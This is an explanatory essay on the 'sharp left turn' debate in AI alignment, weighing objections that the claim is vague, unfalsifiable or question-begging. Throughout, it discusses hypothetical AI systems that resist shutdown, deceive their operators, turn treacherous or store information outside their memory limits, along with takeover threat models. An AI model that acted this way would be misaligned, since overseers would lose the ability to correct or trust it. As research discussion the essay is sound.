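# The sharp left turn: objections that it is vague, unfalsifiable or question-begging

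## The sharp left turn and three objections to how it is argued

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system's abilities extend far beyond what its developers trained it to do, but the properties that kept it safe do not extend with them. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, introduced the name in June 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*. People who expect the event count it among the main reasons why very capable AI could kill everyone. Some critics say the prediction is wrong. Others object that its proponents have stated it too loosely, made it untestable, or argued for it from premises that already assume it. These objections can be sound even if the prediction is true.

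Capabilities are what a system is able to do, such as writing a program or designing a protein. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend, which includes accepting correction and letting them switch it off. Developers try to produce both by training, a process that gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on a large set of examples or tasks. The training distribution is the range of situations this set covers. A system generalizes when it behaves in new situations as it was trained to behave in familiar ones. It can generalize in some respects and fail in others, just as a cook who changes restaurants keeps their knife skills but may stop labelling the food in the fridge.

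### The claim as first stated

The idea reached a wide audience through two posts on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. In the first, *AGI ruin*, published on 5 June 2022, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky (2022) lists many reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He argues that developers cannot train a system to be safe by letting it attempt something lethal and then correcting it, because the attempt would kill them. They have to instil alignment under safe conditions and hope that it carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects that it will not, and later writers often quote his summary that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far.

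Soares's post followed ten days later. He guesses that some team will build a system that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without specific training for its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. He writes that the leap in capabilities will reveal, "in the same stroke", that the system's alignment was shallow. The turn could come from an AI rewriting its own code to become ever smarter, he adds, but it doesn't have to. People outdo chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains, and his argument needs only this kind of difference in generality.

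Soares invents a team called OpenMind to show what the turn would look like from inside a laboratory. The team trains its systems in video games and simulated worlds, and finds that they readily pursue an objective described in plain English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world roughly as they found it. It also gives them moral dilemmas. They learn the right answers as easily as they learn anything else, and OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy.

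Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to persuade itself that bad outcomes were unlikely, and that training still works because it taught clear thinking. The training to accept shutdown fails. The system begins to avoid being switched off, and to deceive its operators when that helps. Soares wrote the ending himself, so the story is not evidence that events would go this way, but it does show how little warning he expects. Until the turn, OpenMind sees exactly what it would see if its systems really were safe.

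### Why capabilities would spread and alignment would not

Soares explains the difference in two steps. First, he thinks that many different kinds of training push a system towards good reasoning. Training a system to win a game, predict a chemical reaction or repair a program rewards accurate and useful thinking, and accurate thinking has a simple underlying logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every sum about bags of apples. Soares calls this an attractor well, like a hollow where a ball rolls to the bottom from wherever on the slope it starts. Yudkowsky's explanation for this pull is that a system with false beliefs makes false predictions, and training then corrects whatever produced them.

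The other step is that nothing similar draws a system towards our goals. A good reasoner can put its reasoning to almost any purpose, so reasoning well does not determine what the purpose is. Suppose a system has acquired a goal that agrees with its developers' wishes in every case they test but departs from them elsewhere. It makes no errors during training, so training has nothing to correct.

Soares thinks the attractor well for capabilities also undermines alignment training. A system that is shut down can't pursue its goal, so a capable reasoner with nearly any goal has a reason to stay on, and that reason works against any training to accept shutdown. Yudkowsky compares such training to teaching a calculator that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the practice problems, but he wouldn't expect it to hold once the system understood arithmetic and faced very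 different problems.

One of the first commenters on Soares's post questioned the link between these ideas. Even if accurate thinking has a common structure, and single-minded pursuit of goals has another that includes resistance to shutdown, the commenter asked why a system would not get close to the first long before the second. The commenter compared the argument to reasoning, before the industrial revolution, that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, people about to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conversion rate is so unfavourable that the conclusion is badly false. This is a good, ordinary objection to a step in an argument, which suggests that the attractor argument has enough content to disagree with.

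Soares does not offer the post as a finished case. He says at the top that he is not terribly happy with it, and when he first names the sharp left turn, he says he is summarizing his point "instead of arguing for it". Critics can fairly hold him to this, but that second admission applies only to the forecast that a turn will come. Just before it, he recounts an exchange with sceptics about human evolution and breaks it off with the remark that disbelieving in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. That remark gives no reason to believe in the problem. The attractor passage, later in the post, is an argument, though only a sketch. He grants that it may not convince, and that convincing a doubter might take a longer discussion of the counterarguments.

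### Who is arguing

Yudkowsky and Soares are still the claim's main defenders. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known recent statement of the wider case that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would exterminate humanity. The book's sharpest critics on method are Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they accuse the book of being vague, untestable and reliant on parables. They have a stake in the answer, as they acknowledge in their opening line, because their critics say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world.

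Several others argue about the sharp left turn in particular, and LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Sharp Left Turn*, lists much of their writing. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked in 2022 on breaking the claim into parts clear enough to examine one by one. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in April 2023 that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied to Pope that October. Beren Millidge, another researcher, argued the reverse of the claim in 2024, that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, tried to reconcile the camps in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), which traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much future systems will learn on their own and how much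 people will supervise them.

### Three charges

A claim is vague when it has no settled content, so that two people can both accept it and mean different things. If a forecaster predicts "significant weather" for Saturday and it drizzles, two farmers can agree about the rain and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. Soares's wording allows some of this vagueness, since he expects "some sort of" turn "at some point". In December 2022, six months after his post, a LessWrong user was still asking the forum how to define the term. LessWrong's own one-sentence definition leaves out the suddenness that Soares's "same stroke" suggests, and what would confirm the claim depends heavily on whether it includes suddenness. Defenders tend to blame readers. In a review of the post, *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, one of them complains that people in the field had read Soares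 and somehow missed the passages on the specific dynamics that break alignment.

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. An example is a mechanic's claim that a car's third gear has a crack 0.2 millimetres long, which no instrument can detect and which will never affect the car. People also use the word more loosely, for claims that could be shown false, but only when it is too late for that to be useful. Critics of the sharp left turn usually have this looser sense in mind. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts something only about superintelligent systems and nothing testable about the systems before them. They do not ask to see an actual unfriendly superintelligence. Soares anticipated this charge and answered it in a footnote, where he names a few things that could change his mind.

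Unlike the other two objections, the charge of question-begging concerns an argument rather than a claim. An argument begs the question when only someone who already accepts its conclusion would accept one of its premises. Suppose a councillor argues that a proposed bypass will fail because it is just like the town's failed road schemes. The bypass's supporters dispute that it shares the flaw that made those schemes fail. Critics make much the same complaint about Soares's central analogy between AI training and human evolution.

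This fault is hard to spot because the reasoning itself may be flawless. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) gives an example. Suppose I believe that Smith is in neither the dining hall nor the library. An acquaintance tells me that Smith is in one or the other, that he is not in the library, and that he is therefore in the dining hall. The argument is valid, but I would grant that Smith is in one of the two rooms only if I already thought he was in the dining hall, so it gives me no reason to change my mind. Someone with independent grounds for that premise, such as having seen Smith walk into the building towards those two rooms, could learn something from the argument. Whether an argument begs the question therefore depends partly on who is listening.

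An argument can have one of these faults without the others. "Significant weather" is vague, but everyone would agree that a windless, cloudless Saturday refuted the forecast. The mechanic's crack has an exact length and place, but no observation counts for or against it. The argument about Smith begs the question, but it is clear, and anyone can test its conclusion by looking into the dining hall. None of these faults makes a conclusion false. The crack may be there, and Smith may be eating his lunch. A critic who establishes one of these charges has removed a reason to believe in the sharp left turn, or shown that nobody has yet given one, but needs a further argument to show that it won't happen.

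In practice, vague claims also tend to be hard to test, because people can reinterpret them after each new observation. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have either reinterpreted their old claims or made claims loose enough to fit anything, and that "the result is the same". That seems right for judging a forecaster's record, but the objections need different remedies. A definition fixes vagueness but may leave the claim as hard to test as before. A better test does not help an argument whose premise the other side rejects.

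### Falsifiability and likelihood ratios

The demand for falsifiable claims comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was impressed as a young man in Vienna by a contrast between Einstein and the psychoanalysts Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies bend light, which was highly improbable by the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought that no human behaviour could have refuted psychoanalysis. He concluded that a scientific theory must be incompatible with some possible observation, and that its supporters must say beforehand which observations would refute it. A single genuine counterexample refutes a universal law, although no number of observations can prove one.

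Soares makes two claims, and this test gives a different result for each. He forecasts that capabilities will leap at some point but gives no date, so uneventful years cannot contradict him. He also claims that alignment fails to follow whenever capabilities leap in this way. This second claim is general, so a single system that made the leap and stayed aligned would count against it, unless its builders had found the technical solution he allows for when he says that alignment fails "by default".

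Even if a theory is unfalsifiable, it is unclear how much that counts against it. Popper himself thought that unscientific theories could be enlightening, and he accepted that scientists often keep a theory despite conflicting evidence. Hilary Putnam later observed that a theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, nobody can be sure whether the theory or one of the assumptions was at fault. John Norton, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, objects that falsifiability is too simple a test for sorting good theories from bad, because the relations between theory and evidence are complicated.

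The main alternative replaces the yes-or-no question with one of degree. It asks how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. That number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, says what to do with it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before the observation, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Both defenders of the sharp left turn have taught this rule, Soares in *Bayes' rule* (2016) and Yudkowsky in *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016), so they can hardly reject it as a standard. In Yudkowsky's example, one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 : 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive result the odds are 3 : 4, or a probability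 of about 43%. If the test had also come back positive for 90% of the healthy, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would have stayed at 1 : 4. Popper's refutation is the extreme case of this rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, if a hypothesis gives an observation no chance of occurring, the hypothesis's probability falls to zero when somebody makes that observation.

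OpenMind's reassuring results, like the useless version of the test, are no evidence either way if they would have come out the same whether or not a turn lay ahead. The ratio is then 1. But suppose a system heading for a turn were a little more likely to show trouble early, so that each clean result had a ratio of 0.9. One such result would barely matter, but ratios from independent observations multiply, so thirty would cut the odds of a turn to about a twenty-fourth of their earlier value. Thirty tests of one system by one team are unlikely to be independent, which would weaken the effect, perhaps a great deal.

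This arithmetic requires an estimate, at least within bounds, of how probable a result would be if the claim were true. Vagueness does the most harm here, because two people can accept the same loose prediction, look at the same result, and disagree about whether the ratio is above or below 1.

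## Strong and weak readings, and the charge of equivocation

After reading Soares's post, the LessWrong user Chris Leong asked which of five ideas belonged to the definition of the sharp left turn. The basic idea seemed to be that capabilities generalize further than values. The phrase might also mean that this happens, or begins to matter, once an AI reaches a certain level of power, and that capabilities grow very fast. Finally, it might mean that the sharp left turn leads to a treacherous turn, and that the switch from seeming aligned to acting treacherously is also very fast.

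Treachery is the easiest element to remove. In a treacherous turn, a system that behaved well only because it was too weak to do otherwise turns on its operators once it expects to win. People often confuse this with a sharp left turn, but OpenMind's systems aren't hiding anything before the turn, because their training to accept shutdown works until then. A sharp left turn can lead to treachery, as it does in the OpenMind story, but a system could go through one without deceiving anyone.

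The level of power matters more. Soares has in mind a system that could threaten the whole world more or less on its own, but alignment could also fail before or after systems reach that level. Another LessWrong contributor compared these cases in September 2022. If alignment fails while systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, researchers can learn from watching it happen. If it fails when systems are far beyond human ability, AI will already have been doing most of the world's scientific research. The contributor thought the worst case was a turn at around human level, where a system is dangerous but hasn't yet been much help. This comparison doesn't settle how fast the change would be, which has caused most of the trouble.

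### The claim in parts

Four months before Leong's question, Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong had published a breakdown of the sharp left turn as a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about. They presented the breakdown as work in progress.

Their claim 1 is that some AI system will do impressive things and keep doing them in new domains, with no training or tuning for those domains. The threat depends on this because nobody is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity, so it would have to do that with abilities it picked up for other purposes. Two optional claims raise the level of risk. Claim 1a is that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time, and claim 1b is that they do so in a sudden jump instead of continuously. Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition. Developers will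 need a different kind of technique, either because the new system gets its abilities in a new way or because it is so much more capable. Claim 3 is that people can't step in. They might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they might notice but not make enough progress on alignment in time.

Krakovna and her colleagues match most of these claims to numbered items in Yudkowsky's list. The exception is the sudden jump, for which they cite no item and suggest some mechanisms of their own.

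Krakovna, one of the people who did most to make the claim precise, still endorsed the breakdown in a later review of the post, but she described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader "consensus" threat model. The broader model requires capabilities to generalize far and people to fail to intervene, but it doesn't require the abilities to arrive together or suddenly. She thought it probably did require a mild form of claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail in some way to apply to more powerful systems. For instance, tools for inspecting a network's internal workings might miss deceptive reasoning. The sharp left turn requires the techniques to be fundamentally inadequate for the transition, but she expected most such failures to have other causes.

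The sharp left turn has two readings, which combine these parts differently. On the strong reading, a sudden, simultaneous jump in capabilities makes earlier alignment methods fail. This combines claims 1, 1a, 1b and 2. On the weak reading, capabilities end up generalizing further than alignment, at whatever speed. This requires only claim 1 and some form of claim 2. Adding the claim that people can't intervene turns either reading into a forecast of disaster.

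Defenders of the sharp left turn don't all choose the same reading. LessWrong's one-sentence definition fits the weak reading. But the LessWrong reviewer who complained about careless readers denies that the sharp left turn is just the observation that capabilities have generalized more than alignment. In the reviewer's account, a network early in training is a loose bundle of habits that together roughly pursue some goals. Training then favours a more coherent agent because it performs better, and nothing ensures that this agent has the bundle's goals. Even in this narrower version, the reviewer allows that the change could be gradual or sudden.

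### What the jump does to the odds

Adding a claim to a prediction can never make the prediction more probable. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each is the probability of a claim, assuming the claims above it in the same reading are true.

| Claim | Probability | Strong reading so far | Weak reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize far (1) | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| In all domains at once (1a) | 0.5 | 45% | left out |
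| In a sudden jump (1b) | 0.5 | 22.5% | left out |
| Alignment methods fail (2) | 0.6 | 13.5% | 54% |
| People can't intervene (3) | 0.7 | about 9% | about 38% |

Someone who holds these views thinks disaster is about four times as likely on the weak reading as on the strong one. Evidence that persuades them of the weak reading may therefore give them very little reason to accept the strong one.

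The table is too generous to the weak reading, though, because it leaves the last two numbers unchanged when the jump drops out. A sudden jump is one of the main reasons to think that old methods would fail and that nobody could respond in time. Suppose that without a simultaneous jump the methods fail with probability 0.3, and people then fail to intervene with probability 0.4. Given claim 1, the simultaneous jump has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total for the weak reading becomes

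0.9 × (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

That is 18%, and more than half of it comes from the cases where there is a jump. A proponent who says the argument doesn't depend on suddenness can't keep their earlier confidence in the rest of the argument without further support. They need reasons to think that methods would fail, and that people would fail to replace them, even if the change were gradual.

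### The charge

To equivocate is to use an expression in two senses and rely on whichever is convenient. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat as close to the station. When a tenant complains about the forty-minute walk, he says that anything in the same town is close, but he still charges the rent of a flat next to the station.

The charge against proponents of the sharp left turn has the same form. When sceptics doubt that AI will leap forward, proponents reply that their argument doesn't depend on a leap, only on capabilities eventually outrunning alignment. But when researchers propose to improve alignment step by step as systems improve, proponents say the turn will undo that work, which seems to require a leap. Someone who accepted the modest claim has then apparently agreed to dismiss most of the field's research.

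Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a closely related accusation against Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says that Yudkowsky often equivocates between saying that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first statement and rejects the second. The two are nearly equivalent if the jump in capability is big and sudden enough, because the systems available for experiments will then have little in common with the one used in the critical try, but they differ greatly if progress is gradual. Christiano sees no need for a drastic leap from low to high intelligence in the foreseeable ways of building AI, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable. He says that he is mostly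 stating his disagreements without arguing for them, so his accusation identifies a possible equivocation but doesn't prove that Yudkowsky's case depends on it.

Soares sometimes claims that the turn will be fast. In the OpenMind story, he writes that when the system turns, "the capabilities quickly improve outside of its training distribution". He also tells sceptics that the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in the curves for measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. But his restatement near the end says only that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" once they start to generalize really well, which is almost word for word the weak reading. In a footnote he describes the turn as something like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", without saying how long it takes to reach that point.

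The post contains both readings, but that doesn't show that Soares equivocated, because a writer can believe the strong claim and rest his argument on the weak one. It matters more which reading he relies on when he rejects other people's research, as he did at length in a follow-up post. There he went through about a dozen approaches and judged that at least nine either assumed the central problem away or hoped to avoid it. He wrote most of his opponents' lines himself, in imaginary dialogues, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them in important ways.

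The approach that best fits the charge is eliciting latent knowledge. Developers would train a second network alongside the main system to report what the main system knows. If the system began to consider deception, the second network would reveal it, and further training could correct it. Soares objects that the system's concepts might rapidly become unreadable to the second network. He says the plan assumes that most gains come from "the slow grind of gradient descent", the step-by-step adjustment used in training, and that systems don't "rapidly become highly capable" in new domains. If the concepts changed slowly, developers might be able to update the second network as they went along. But Soares also argues that, at any speed, a second network that kept up with such a capable system would itself have taken a sharp left turn, and developers would have to find a way to keep it honest.

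Most of Soares's other replies don't depend on speed. To the suggestion that developers train AI to be truthful, he answers that they don't know how to instil truthfulness or why it would survive the turn any better than other desirable properties. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had observed that capabilities and alignment are hard to separate in current systems. Soares replies that this is little reason to expect them to stay together. Vivek Hebbar suggested that every step of training teaches a system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve, so with the right objective it could become capable and aligned together. Soares answers that many of the gains will come from outside training, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. Speed does matter in his response to Eric Drexler's proposal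 to divide AI into narrow services, because he expects less restricted systems to end the world before people using the narrow ones could save it. But this is a claim about which would happen first, and it doesn't require a sudden gain in capability from either kind of system.

On this evidence, the simple charge of equivocation is mostly wrong about Soares. His replies do rely on a claim that the weak reading leaves out, but that claim is more about where capabilities come from than how fast they arrive. If a system gained all its abilities through its developers' training, the developers would have a chance to shape its goals at every step. Capabilities might still generalize further than alignment, but Soares could no longer say that Hebbar was assuming the problem away. Soares makes the same point in his first objection to eliciting latent knowledge, which is that the latest capability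 gains might not have come from gradient descent.

One of the researchers whose views Soares had presented through an imaginary speaker saw the disagreement in a similar place. He took Soares to believe that capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any AGI would end up with. He agreed that his own approaches wouldn't help much if that was right, but he thought it unlikely and so worked on other scenarios. If many structures were possible and the deadly one was only the default, he thought stronger oversight could plausibly lead to a different one. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on truthful AI, admired Soares's original post but still wanted to know what exactly would count as a sharp left turn.

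The argument over speed came back in 2025 with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained that they hardly explained why they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, even though everything that followed depended on it. Vaniver (2025), discussing the review on LessWrong, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares think an explosion likely but not necessary, and that the AI in the book's extinction story decides it can't yet risk one. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same line in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement. They write that the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence, "doesn't affect the outcome". Their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world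 until it surpasses us. They think the possibility of a fast takeoff matters because it means that people must act soon. As an example of sudden progress, they point out that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to complete the trip.

In a reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review, Collier admitted that her wording had been too extreme. But she maintained that the book's core premise needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

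The two sides are partly defending different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares may not need a discontinuity to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they need something like one to argue that developers can't learn enough from earlier systems to prevent it. Vaniver says the book explicitly claims a great difference between current AI and what comes later. He thinks it is probably right to call present work irrelevant for that reason, though he suggests "insufficient" may be the clearer word. But a great difference doesn't have to appear suddenly. Concorde had very little in common with the Wright brothers' plane, but engineers got from one to the other by building and testing the planes in between. A sudden jump in AI would leave developers no intermediate systems to learn from.

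### What the weak reading supports

Some of the proponents' conclusions depend only on the weak reading. If capabilities eventually generalize further than alignment, a method's success on today's systems doesn't show that it will work on much more capable ones, and someone has to work out how to make alignment carry over. Soares's complaint that hardly anyone was working on this problem doesn't depend on speed either.

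Disaster is also possible no matter how gradual the change is, because people might see the problem and still fail to solve it. Christiano worries about something like this, because he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He accepts something close to the weak reading, since he expects AI to learn a good model of the world more robustly than it learns to be nice. But he also thinks experiments can teach researchers a lot, so someone can accept the weak reading without giving up on gradual alignment work.

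The weak reading alone does not support the conclusion that trouble will come without warning, or that research on current systems will be useless when it does. If capabilities grow gradually, some systems will probably try to deceive their operators and do it badly, and developers can study them. But a change that takes several months, though gradual in one sense, may still be too fast for researchers to find out what went wrong and fix it. The case for acting early falls between the strong and weak readings, because it requires a reasonable chance of a jump but not a confident prediction of one.

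The weak reading also leaves open how far capabilities get ahead. A system that could do almost any job, and behaved badly in only one unfamiliar situation out of a million, would satisfy it. Hardly anyone would call that a sharp left turn, and a developer might reasonably hope to find and repair the failure. To get from the weak reading to extinction, proponents have to argue that the gap will be large and that it will affect the behaviour that matters most, such as accepting shutdown. Soares tries to do this by arguing that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. That argument doesn't depend on speed, and the case from the weak reading relies on it more than the case from the strong one does.

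### Two attempts at a sharper definition

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda proposed a more measurable reading in September 2022. They treated a sharp left turn as the sudden appearance of an ability when a model reaches a certain size, and asked whether developers could predict it. On seven tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size, but the probability that models gave to the correct answer had already been rising smoothly. This can happen because accuracy counts only the answers a model gets right. A hundredfold increase in its chance of giving the right answer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, still leaves the score close to zero.

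Perez and Nanda suggested measuring the probability of deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in the same way, before any model was capable of it. They later clarified that this might show whether such behaviour was coming, but not when. One commenter asked which point on a smooth curve was supposed to indicate that a jump was coming. Nanda still expected abrupt changes inside networks to be important.

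Another commenter doubted that they were discussing the same concept as Soares, and that seems right. By their definition, a model that suddenly became good at arithmetic would have taken a sharp left turn even if its alignment stayed the same. They discuss deception as another ability that might suddenly emerge, whereas Soares predicts that good behaviour instilled by training will stop holding. A reply to Leong had relayed a similar proposal, which defines the turn as the point where performance starts to improve faster with a model's size or data. Both proposals replace the original claim with one that is easier to test. Evidence about either helps in judging whether capabilities jump, but is little help in judging whether alignment keeps up.

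Byrnes stays closer to Soares. For him, the turn is the transition from AI that can't do open-ended, autonomous learning to AI that can. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. He thinks this kind of progress takes three abilities: producing ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on those without limit. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not have all three to any significant degree, mainly because they couldn't permanently revise what they knew based on what they had worked out.

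He also uses this to explain why alignment would fail. A system that keeps discovering things gives itself new options, and so ends up in situations its training never covered. In those situations, as Yudkowsky also argues, false beliefs still lead to errors that expose them, but bad goals do not. Byrnes would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

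Byrnes's definition makes the claim more precise. It keeps the failure of alignment, gives a reason for it, and identifies a change that people could look for, namely a system that keeps improving over long periods without humans supplying new data or better training. It also makes explicit the assumption behind Soares's answer to Hebbar that a system will gain much of its ability on its own. But Byrnes gives up the sudden jump, and the old name makes that hard to convey. One reader told him that they understood the transition and found it scary, but the words "sharp left turn" still made them picture something getting out of control overnight.

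## Whether the argument needs to name a mechanism

Byrnes specifies what would be new about a system that had taken a sharp left turn. Soares was less specific in his posts of June and July 2022. Several readers objected that proponents predict alignment will fail when capabilities spread, but don't explain what changes inside the system, in what order, or why training wouldn't correct the fault.

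### What readers asked for

Christiano made part of this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which he published between Soares's two posts. He calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about behaviour outside the training distribution "pretty sloppy". Many of the points seem roughly right to him, but too loose to support a conclusion several steps away. Small doubts do add up. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the chance that all five are right is only about a third.

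In a comment on Soares's second post, Christiano wrote more specifically that Soares had talked about new ways for AI to gain capabilities but had said little about why existing alignment work couldn't deal with them. Christiano didn't think it helped to talk about a capabilities well until Soares explained what it looked like, why it posed different problems from ordinary training, and why particular safety methods would fail there.

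Another reader tried to reconstruct the argument and found four possible reasons to expect a turn. A system might learn a goal that matches its developers' wishes only during training. It might tamper with its reward or seek power. Its capabilities might jump. Or it might learn a great deal between one training update and the next. None of these satisfied the reader, who asked why anyone should concentrate on AGI when researchers could already study mistaken goals and reward tampering in existing systems. A jump in capabilities would make a bad goal more dangerous but wouldn't create one. Learning between updates might escape correction, but the reader saw no reason to think it especially likely to go wrong.

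Soares comes closest to an answer in his second post, where he says that a system's latest gains might not have come from gradient descent. This would explain why training might not correct a fault, but it gives no reason to expect the fault. An imaginary speaker in the post, representing the sceptical researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, suggests that a little cleverness in training might be enough. Soares replies that the problem appears by default, "in a pretty robust way". He proposes that both sides list the training methods they know of so that he can explain why each would fail, but he leaves this for another time. Those explanations would have answered much of the objection.

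### How capabilities could jump

Others tried to supply a mechanism. In August 2022, Krakovna and her colleagues broke the claim into components and suggested that capabilities would generalize widely if a system did some of its learning or reasoning outside the training process.

Suppose a model discovers a faster way to improve than gradient descent. It might write documents for itself to read later, or search for prompts that get better work out of it. At first this adds little to what training provides, but as the model gets better at it, most of its new knowledge comes from this process, and its developers have less and less influence over what it learns. Pope, who rejects the argument, describes the supposed result in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) as an "inner thing" that gains capabilities much faster than training can insert them.

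A jump could also happen during training. A network may at first handle each kind of problem with separate rules of thumb, one set for chess and another for chemistry. Training may then produce a general method of learning that outperforms them all. Once this method replaces the rules, the system learns faster wherever the method applies, including in domains where it never had rules.

Memory might have a similar effect. If developers let a model keep what it learns, its knowledge may grow past some critical point, after which safety methods that had seemed to work may fail. Limiting the memory might not help, because people act on a model's outputs and what they later tell the model carries traces of those outputs. The model can therefore store information in the outside world. Krakovna and her colleagues also imagine that some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step,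 could set off a faster way of thinking, so that the same computing power would produce a week's worth of thought instead of a day's.

Finally, the lack of one skill might hold back many others. Their main example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is an AI and of how people train and use it. A model might gradually get better at programming, persuasion and planning without being able to apply them to its own situation. When it acquires this knowledge, all these skills become more useful at the same time.

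Byrnes makes much the same point with his three abilities of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he writes that evolution does something similar with genes and scientists do it with theories. The process stalls if any part is missing. A system that only generates ideas will produce a lot of nonsense unless people sort through it, and a system that can't accumulate them keeps starting again from the same place.

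Selection may be the hardest part to automate. AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess, had the rules built in, including a test for checkmate, so it could play against itself and determine the winner with certainty. Proof checkers provide the same certainty in mathematics. Nobody has such a test for law, military strategy or running a business. But mathematicians managed for centuries without proof checkers because they could tell whether an idea made sense, an ability that Byrnes calls discernment. Discernment can improve with practice even without a perfect test. Byrnes expects that an AI with discernment in every field, and the ability to build on its own results, could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

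### Why alignment would fail as well

All these mechanisms would explain a jump in capabilities. They do much less to explain a failure of alignment.

| What changes | Why capabilities would jump | What follows for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns outside training | The new process is faster | A fault would be harder to correct, but nothing here causes one |
| A general method replaces special rules | The method works in new domains | Good behaviour that depended on the old rules may disappear |
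| The system gains memory | Knowledge builds up | Early tests may mislead |
| The system acquires a missing skill | Other skills become more useful | A system with bad goals can hide them better |
| The system generates, selects and accumulates ideas | Discoveries build on each other | New options may expose a difference between its goals and ours |

The loss of old rules and the arrival of new options come closest to explaining why alignment would fail. But neither makes failure inevitable, as Christiano argued in his comment on Soares's second post. He listed several ways capabilities might grow inside a system. It might search for good plans or hypotheses internally, reason about how to think better, or design new algorithms. Patterns of thought might also compete within it, and those that gained influence might take over whether or not they served its goals. Christiano thought some of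 these posed real problems, but none seemed fatal to him. He argued that if a system is aligned before it starts choosing how to think, it will try to think in ways that keep it aligned. If it invents a risky algorithm, it has the same reason as its developers to make the algorithm safe. He granted that it could try and fail, but so could future generations of humans. On this view, whether alignment survives a leap in capabilities depends on what the system was like beforehand.

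Byrnes is undecided on the same point. He imagines an AI that uses its powers of discovery to design proteins, but not to find creative new ways of satisfying its own drives. Soares has argued that such powers require a system to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconsider what it is doing, which causes trouble. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this. He calls the step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", and says he would want to know more about the algorithm and how developers had trained it. He is pessimistic overall, but his explanation of why capabilities would jump is much firmer than his explanation of why alignment would fail.

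The LessWrong reviewer who complained about careless readers does offer a mechanism for the failure, in which training replaces a loose set of habits with a coherent agent that needn't share their goals. This explains what changes and in what order. It explains less well why training wouldn't correct the result, because an agent whose goals made it perform badly in training would lose out to one whose goals didn't. So the new goals can differ from the old ones only where training doesn't test them, which brings the argument back to Soares's original point. The reviewer also admits to not understanding the problem well.

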